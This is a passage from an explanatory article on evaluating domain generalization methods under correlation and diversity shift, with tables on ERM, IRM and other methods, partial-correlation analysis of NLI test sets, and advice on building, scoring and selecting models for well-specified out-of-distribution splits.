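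A correlation shift does not always disrupt the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy. ImageNet-V2 has one of the largest estimated correlation shifts in the table, yet Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relation on it. Perhaps ordinary classifiers hardly use the features that changed, or all use them to about the same extent.

### Two rankings of the same methods

Ye and colleagues tested ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method gets +1 if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. Its ranking score is the sum of these values.

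| Method | Diversity datasets, average accuracy | Diversity score | ColoredMNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4% | +1 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% | −2 |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
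| Group DRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |

No method has a positive score on both kinds of shift. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.08, so knowing a method's rank under one kind of shift barely helps predict its rank under the other.

The scores are crude, however. MMD has one of the two highest diversity scores even though its average accuracy on those datasets is lower than ERM's. Its lead of almost 21 points over ERM on ColoredMNIST counts no more than a loss of 1.2 points on CelebA. VREx and Group DRO have positive correlation scores only because of ColoredMNIST.

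Rankings also differ among the three correlation-shift datasets. IRM is best on ColoredMNIST but worse than ERM on CelebA, and RSC is best on NICO but worse than ERM on the other two. Knowing the kind of shift is therefore not enough to choose a method. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that the complexity of the spurious signal matters too. Methods that use group labels should do well when the signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, and less well under the subtler shifts in DomainBed.

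In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) also found that the best method depends on the type of shift, the dataset and the attribute. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, creating the shifts by changing how often each combination of attributes appeared in training. With spurious correlations, the most consistent method was using a generative network to produce training images with the attribute changed. When some attribute values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent.

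### Language models on seven test sets

Comparing scores on two OOD test sets is further complicated because a generally better model tends to do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect with partial correlation, which measures whether two quantities still vary together after accounting for a third.

They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. At several points during training, they measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others. For each OOD test set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and calculated how far the model was from it at each point $t$:

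$$e_t^d = \text{acc}_{OOD}^d(t) - f^d(\text{acc}_{ID}(t)).$$

The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between these differences. If it is positive, a model that does better than expected on one test set tends to do so on the other too.

When the fitted curves are straight lines, the partial correlation follows from the three ordinary ones:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1}r_{2}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1}^2)(1-r_{2}^2)}},$$

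where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two OOD accuracies, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with ID accuracy. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both 0.9 and $r_{12}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is −0.05. The two test sets appear to agree closely, but only because both follow ID accuracy.

Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. The choice of test set also matters for final accuracy. The table compares the largest model from each of the two families they tested, after training on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing would give 50%.

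| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS (targets simple heuristics) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The models differ by only 2 points on SNLI, but OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS. Which model appears to generalize better therefore depends on the dataset used to test them.

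The partial correlations are harder to interpret, because OPT does little better than guessing on several of the test sets. If a model that is guessing starts to answer "yes" more often during training, its accuracy rises on a test set where most correct answers are "yes" and falls on one where most are "no". This alone would produce a negative partial correlation, whatever features the model uses.

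The study also compares stages of training within each model rather than different training methods, and both model families are much weaker than current ones. It is good evidence against relying on a single OOD test set, but two test sets might still rank methods alike if both penalized reliance on the same spurious feature and the models scored well above chance on each.

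## How should a discriminating split be built and scored?

To build a split that separates the ID-optimal classifier from the invariant one, a researcher needs a specific feature to test, such as the chest tube. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the suspected feature and record, for every example, whether it is present.
2. In each domain, measure how well the feature predicts the label.
3. Choose training domains where the relation is strong and a test domain where it disappears or reverses.
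4. Train two reference classifiers with the same architecture and tuning, one with access to the feature and one without.
5. Compare them on both distributions. The classifier with access should win ID and lose OOD.

Correlation with the label is not enough for the second step, because a correlated feature can still be redundant. The researcher should compare examples with similar core features, as Rueckel and colleagues did when they sorted X-rays by the size of the lung collapse.

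The fourth step is easy when the feature can be removed. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) removes the colour from ColoredMNIST and trains a classifier on the grey images. The classifier's worst-case error is 25%, the share of flipped labels, however the colours change. Researchers cannot remove chest tubes from thousands of X-rays as cleanly, but they can balance the training data so that a tube no longer predicts the label.

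Balancing can discard most of the data. Suppose the classes are equally common and a feature agrees with the label in 80% of the examples. The four combinations of label and feature make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the data, so cutting each to 10% of the original data leaves 40% of the examples. At 95% agreement, only 10% are left. The classifier with access to the feature should therefore train on a random sample of the same size. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the feature with the effect of having less data.

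If the classifier with access does better on both distributions, the relation has not changed enough. If it does worse on both, the network was probably relying on a feature that did not help even in training, which can happen with limited data. This second result does not make the split well-specified.

### Three ways to change the relation

The most direct way to build a discriminating split is to edit or resample the data. Waterbirds and Spawrious do this with artificial images, but it also works with existing images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* rearranges PACS into a two-class task, "urban" (dog, guitar, house, person) versus "non-urban" (elephant, giraffe, horse). One new domain takes its urban images from the cartoons and its non-urban images from the art paintings. A second does the opposite, and the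 third contains the original photos.

| Held-out domain | ERM | TCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| Photos | 97.6% | 65.0% |
| Average | 57.2% | 63.4% |

ERM does worse than chance on the first two domains. On the original PACS, which has seven classes instead of two, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured ERM's accuracy at 88.1% on art and 78.0% on cartoons. The images are the same, so the new pairing of style and class probably causes the failure. When the photos are held out, the training data contains both opposite pairings, which roughly cancel, so style is nearly useless and the split is probably misspecified.

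Resampling lets the researcher control the shift, but that shift may never occur in practice. Natural interventions, such as the pandemic that Salaudeen and colleagues suggest using, produce real shifts that the researcher can't control. Smaller changes in how hospitals collect data can have a similar effect. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site's training notes were selected because they were likely to mention it. When that site later sends all its ordinary notes, the classifier overestimates substance abuse there because it has learned to associate the site's style with substance abuse.

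A researcher can't choose how much such an event changes the relation, and other things may change with it. If both reference classifiers lose about the same amount of accuracy, the new images are probably just harder, like the blurry ones in the Gaussian example.

### Adjusting the shift by degrees

The third way is to make the strength of the relation adjustable. DeconDTN is a software toolkit that does this for text from two sources. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the source, each 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues describe the relation between them with

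$$\log_{10}\alpha=\log_{10}\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

At a value of 0, positive examples are equally common in both sources. At −0.6, they are about four times as common in source 0, and at 0.6, about four times as common in source 1. The toolkit samples existing documents to reach the chosen value and keeps all of a patient's notes in the same subset. In the experiments, the two labels were equally common overall, and so were the two sources, so only the pairing of label and source changed.

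We can calculate the effect on the two ideal classifiers if we assume the text contains a normally distributed core feature with signal 1, the source is always recognizable, and the feature and source are independent given the label. With training at −0.6, the source agrees with the label about 80% of the time. The ID-optimal classifier is 95.5% accurate when the source points to the right label and 62.1% accurate when it points to the wrong one.

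| $\log_{10}\alpha$ in testing | Source points to the right label | ID-optimal classifier | Invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 91% | 92.4% | 84.1% |
| −0.6 (as in training) | 80% | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| −0.3 | 67% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 65.1% | 84.1% |

The two classifiers tie at about −0.29, and every test set above that value gives a well-specified split.

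Tan and colleagues trained at a shift parameter of −0.6, used 0.6 as their OOD test and also tested at values from −1 to 1. They trained ERM with five random seeds on each of three two-source datasets: clinical notes about drug abuse (SHAC), hospital notes for predicting death (MIMIC-Location) and online hate speech. Across these runs, the shift parameter predicted OOD worst-group accuracy, with $R^2$ values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97, but ID worst-group accuracy did not.

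The first result is a useful warning, but the evidence is limited because it comes from five runs of one method, all selected for high worst-group accuracy on validation data. These runs cover a narrow range of ID scores, and Teney and colleagues showed that a narrow range can hide a positive or negative trend. A wider set of models might show either trend or none.

The second result follows partly from arithmetic. A fixed classifier's average accuracy depends only on its accuracy on the two kinds of example in the table and on how common each kind is. It must therefore fall steadily as the misleading kind becomes more common, and over this range it is nearly linear in $\log_{10}\alpha$.

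If the groups are the four combinations of label and source, resampling changes the size of each group but not how accurately the classifier labels it, so worst-group accuracy would stay the same apart from chance. The groups in this experiment are therefore presumably broader, such as all the documents from one source. With accuracies for all four combinations, a researcher can calculate average accuracy at any resampling setting without building another test set.

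The toolkit is also limited to two sources and two labels, and the experiments shifted the relation in only one direction. Tan and colleagues recommend testing both directions because earlier work found that results may differ between them.

### How large does the gap have to be?

A split can be well-specified by too small a margin to be useful in practice. In the earlier Gaussian example with $a=b=1$, the invariant classifier is more accurate out of distribution whenever the OOD signal $m$ of the spurious feature is below 0.414. The next table compares three values of $m$ below that threshold. The fifth column gives the number of test images needed for the accuracy gap to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), assuming both classifiers are tested on the same images.

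| $m$ | ID-optimal classifier | Invariant classifier | Gap (points) | Test images needed | Best possible weight on the spurious feature | Accuracy at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 83.0% | 84.1% | 1.1 | about 4,800 | 0.35 | 85.5% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | 8.1 | about 110 | 0 | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 34.1 | about 10 | −1 | 92.1% |

With 1,000 test images, a single accuracy near 83% has a standard error of 1.2 points. The gap at $m=0.35$ is slightly smaller than that, so the wrong classifier would often score higher. At $m=0$, the gap is about six times its standard error.

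The last two columns show another problem with a small gap. At $m=0.35$, the spurious feature is still informative, so the best possible classifier uses it with a reduced weight, and a method could rank first without being invariant. When the correlation reverses, the best classifier gives the feature a weight of the opposite sign, although nothing in the training data would normally lead a method to do that. The invariant classifier is the best possible one only at $m=0$, where the feature is useless. This is a good reason to include a test set with no correlation, even if another test set has a reversed one.

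Differences between training runs also matter. The next table shows OOD worst-group accuracy from Tan and colleagues, with the standard deviation over five runs. Downsampling discards examples until source and label are unrelated, so it can serve as a reference that cannot use the shortcut.

| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% ± 3 | 37% ± 6 | 51% ± 5 |
| Downsampling | 87% ± 2 | 47% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
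| IRM | 85% ± 2 | 40% ± 5 | 51% ± 3 |
| Group DRO | 84% ± 3 | 36% ± 9 | 50% ± 5 |

On SHAC, downsampling beats ERM by 4 points, about 2.5 standard errors. IRM beats ERM by 2 points, but that is only about 1.2 standard errors, too small to establish from these runs that it helped. The gap on the other two datasets is 10 points, which makes a partial improvement easier to detect, but the spread between runs is also larger, so five runs would still be too few to detect a small one.

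Downsampling should also be a baseline that any new method has to beat, because it had the highest average of the methods tested despite training on less data.

### Can the training data reveal the unstable feature?

A method can fail on a well-specified split because the training data do not show which feature is unstable. Suppose ColoredMNIST had a single training domain where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. In one possible test domain, colour's agreement falls to 10%, while in another, shape's agreement does. The training data are the same for both, so a method without outside knowledge has to produce the same classifier. If that classifier follows shape, it scores 75% in the first test domain and 10% in the second.

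The two standard training domains avoid this problem because colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two domains, while shape agrees at the same rate in both. A method can therefore identify colour as the feature whose agreement with the label varies, but it still has to assume that agreement which varies a little in training may vary much more later.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives a related condition, that the training domains together contain every combination of the causal and spurious factors. It terms such domains sufficient and diverse, and proves that, under its other assumptions, a classifier that is optimal on them can generalize. Spawrious does not meet this condition, since its training data contain no dachshunds in deserts. ColoredMNIST meets it, because every digit appears in both colours, but the most accurate classifier on the pooled data still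 relies on colour. So when the spurious feature adds information about the label, covering every combination is not enough, and the feature's relation to the label also has to vary.

How many training domains does a method need? Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2024, prove a lower bound. They imagine $N$ possible inputs whose correct labels can differ from one domain to another. The best classifier gives each input the label it has in most domains. Let $\eta$ measure how one-sided these majorities are, so that the majority label is correct in at least a share $(1+\eta)/2$ of the domains. With $E$ training domains, even the best learning method has, in the worst case, an expected excess error of at least

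$$c\,\min\left(\frac{N-1}{E\eta},\ \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and the excess is measured against the best classifier. When the second term is the smaller one, halving the bound takes four times as many domains.

The bound holds even with unlimited data from every domain, because each domain gives each input only one label, no matter how many images are sampled from that domain. If 60% of all domains give an input the same label, a majority vote of three randomly chosen domains yields that label only 65% of the time, while a vote of 101 yields it about 98% of the time.

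By this standard, most benchmarks have few domains. Wang and colleagues count between three and six in each DomainBed dataset, including the one held out for testing. In WILDS, Camelyon17 has five domains, FMoW has 80, and the wildlife dataset has 323. Wang and colleagues say their theorem predicts that future methods will fail on datasets like ColoredMNIST.

That prediction goes too far because, in the theorem's worst case, the correct label of an input varies from domain to domain. ColoredMNIST has a core feature that stays the same, so two domains can be enough to reveal it. The theorem also requires at least as many training domains as the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually far larger than the number of domains in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bound would be even higher with fewer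 domains, but do not prove it.

They also ran an experiment on ColoredMNIST, drawing each training domain's colour-flip probability at random between 0 and 1 and testing on a domain with random colours.

| Training domains | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Accuracy rises with the number of domains, as the theorem would suggest, but a simpler explanation is that colour's average agreement with the label approaches 50% as random domains are added. Some domains pair colour and label one way and some the other. The ID-optimal classifier predicts from colour only if the average agreement is above 75% or below 25%. If the domains are equally large, this happens in 1 of 4 draws with two domains, 1 of 12 with four, and about 1 of 200 with ten. So adding domains this way usually makes the split misspecified, and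 ERM does well on its own.

A designer can add domains without this side effect by varying the strength of the relation but not its direction. If colour's agreement with the label ranged from 75% to 95% across 20 training domains and averaged 85%, the data would provide much more evidence that colour is unstable, but the ID-optimal classifier would still rely on colour.

### What should the score measure?

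Average accuracy can improve without improving on the domain that matters. On ColoredMNIST, the TCRI paper reports average accuracies of 55.6% for ARM, which adapts to unlabelled test data, and 51.5% for ERM. Nearly all of the difference comes from the domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. On the reversed domain, ARM scores 10.2% and ERM 10.0%.

Reporting the score on the worst domain or group exposes this, but that score needs a baseline too. One version of TCRI scores 54.7%, 56.4% and 50.6% on the three domains. Its worst score is 40 points above ERM's, but a coin flip would score 50% on all three. The paper takes the small differences between domains as a sign that the method uses information that holds in all of them. That may be partly true, but a classifier that has learned almost nothing also scores consistently across domains. On the rearranged PACS, TCRI's steady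 scores of 62% to 65% could come partly from predicting the more common class.

A benchmark should report the scores of three simple baselines alongside those of the methods: random guessing, always choosing the most common label, and the reference classifier without access to the spurious feature. On MIMIC-Location, even downsampling had a worst-group accuracy of 47%, below the 50% expected from a coin flip. A method that beat ERM by 10 points there would rely less on the source but would still not be a good classifier.

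Salaudeen and Koyejo also warn against averaging over datasets, Stanford HAI reports. DomainBed's overall average hid IRM's large lead on ColoredMNIST. An average can also make a difference look general when one dataset produces most of it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters by holding out one whole training domain at a time, ERM's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. About 80% of that drop came from ColoredMNIST, where ERM fell from 52.0% to 34.2%.

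A researcher who needs a single number could average results over only the splits that pass the reference check. It would also help to report each result as the share of the gap between ERM and the reference that the method closes. In Tan and colleagues' table, IRM closes 50% of the gap on SHAC, 30% on MIMIC-Location and none on hate speech. These shares are unreliable when the gap is small, so they need error bars.

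### Choosing the model to test

Selecting the version of a method with the highest held-out ID accuracy favors versions that use the spurious feature. In the Gaussian example with $m=0$, this rule would reject a version that is 3.4 points less accurate ID but 7.4 points more accurate OOD.

The choice of selection data can have a very large effect on the scores of real methods. The TCRI paper reports that IRM and ERM both score 10.0% on the reversed ColoredMNIST domain with ID selection. With selection on data from the test domain, IRM scores 51.0% and ERM scores 26.5%. Better selection did not solve the problem, since 51.0% is still close to guessing, but ID selection would have hidden the difference between the two methods.

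Teney and colleagues criticize a study that found newer network architectures more useful than domain generalization methods, because the study selected models this way and trained all of them for a fixed, large number of epochs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the advantage of selecting on the test domain by disallowing early stopping. Holding out a training domain is more realistic, but it works badly with only two training domains, because each candidate then trains on a single domain, which can't reveal which feature is unstable. This may explain ERM's 34.2% on ColoredMNIST.

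TCRI learns one representation meant to be stable and another meant to vary by domain, and instead selects the version in which the two are closest to independent given the label. This rule needs no data from the test domain, but it depends on the method's causal assumptions and can't be applied directly to ERM.

A benchmark with an adjustable shift can supply a separate validation set. Models could be trained at $\log_{10}\alpha=-0.6$, selected at 0 and tested at 0.6. Every method, including ERM, should get the same validation set, because otherwise the benchmark would compare selection rules as well as methods. Better selection may still not fix ERM's poor OOD performance, since Tan and colleagues found no point during training at which its OOD worst-group accuracy came close to its ID worst-group accuracy.

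### What would be lost by using only these splits?

Many failures on new domains are not caused by a changed correlation. A tumour classifier can fail on an unfamiliar stain, and a benchmark with only well-specified splits might never test for this. *NICO++* (2023) argues for nearly the opposite design and proves two bounds to support the view that a benchmark evaluates generalization best when the inputs change a lot but their relation to the label changes little. The two designs measure different abilities, and a hospital needs a classifier with both. Yu and colleagues recommend several test domains, which would allow a benchmark to include both kinds of split and report their results separately.

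The invariant classifier's accuracy is a useful reference but not an upper limit, although well-specified splits can give the impression that invariance is always the goal. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies problems where the best classifier differs substantially between domains. When no single classifier does well in all of them, a model can do better than the invariant classifier by using unlabelled examples to work out which domain it is in. ARM, for example, scored 81.9% on the ColoredMNIST domain with 90% colour agreement, where shape alone allows 75%. The paper also points out that on many standard vision datasets a single classifier does well everywhere, which helps explain why ERM is hard to beat there.

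The procedure also covers only features that someone has thought of and can label. Tan and colleagues note that balancing becomes impractical when a feature has hundreds of values, such as rare illnesses or medicines, because the rarest value limits how much data is left. Continuous features such as pollution levels or smoking intensity do not divide into groups.

Finally, a designer who looks only for splits where the invariant classifier does better will leave out shifts where a spurious feature is useful. Publishing results for the whole range of shifts avoids this. In the two-source example, the ID-optimal classifier is better when the source predicts the right label more than about 66% of the time. A hospital that expects 75% would do better with that classifier, while one that expects 50% would do better with the invariant one.
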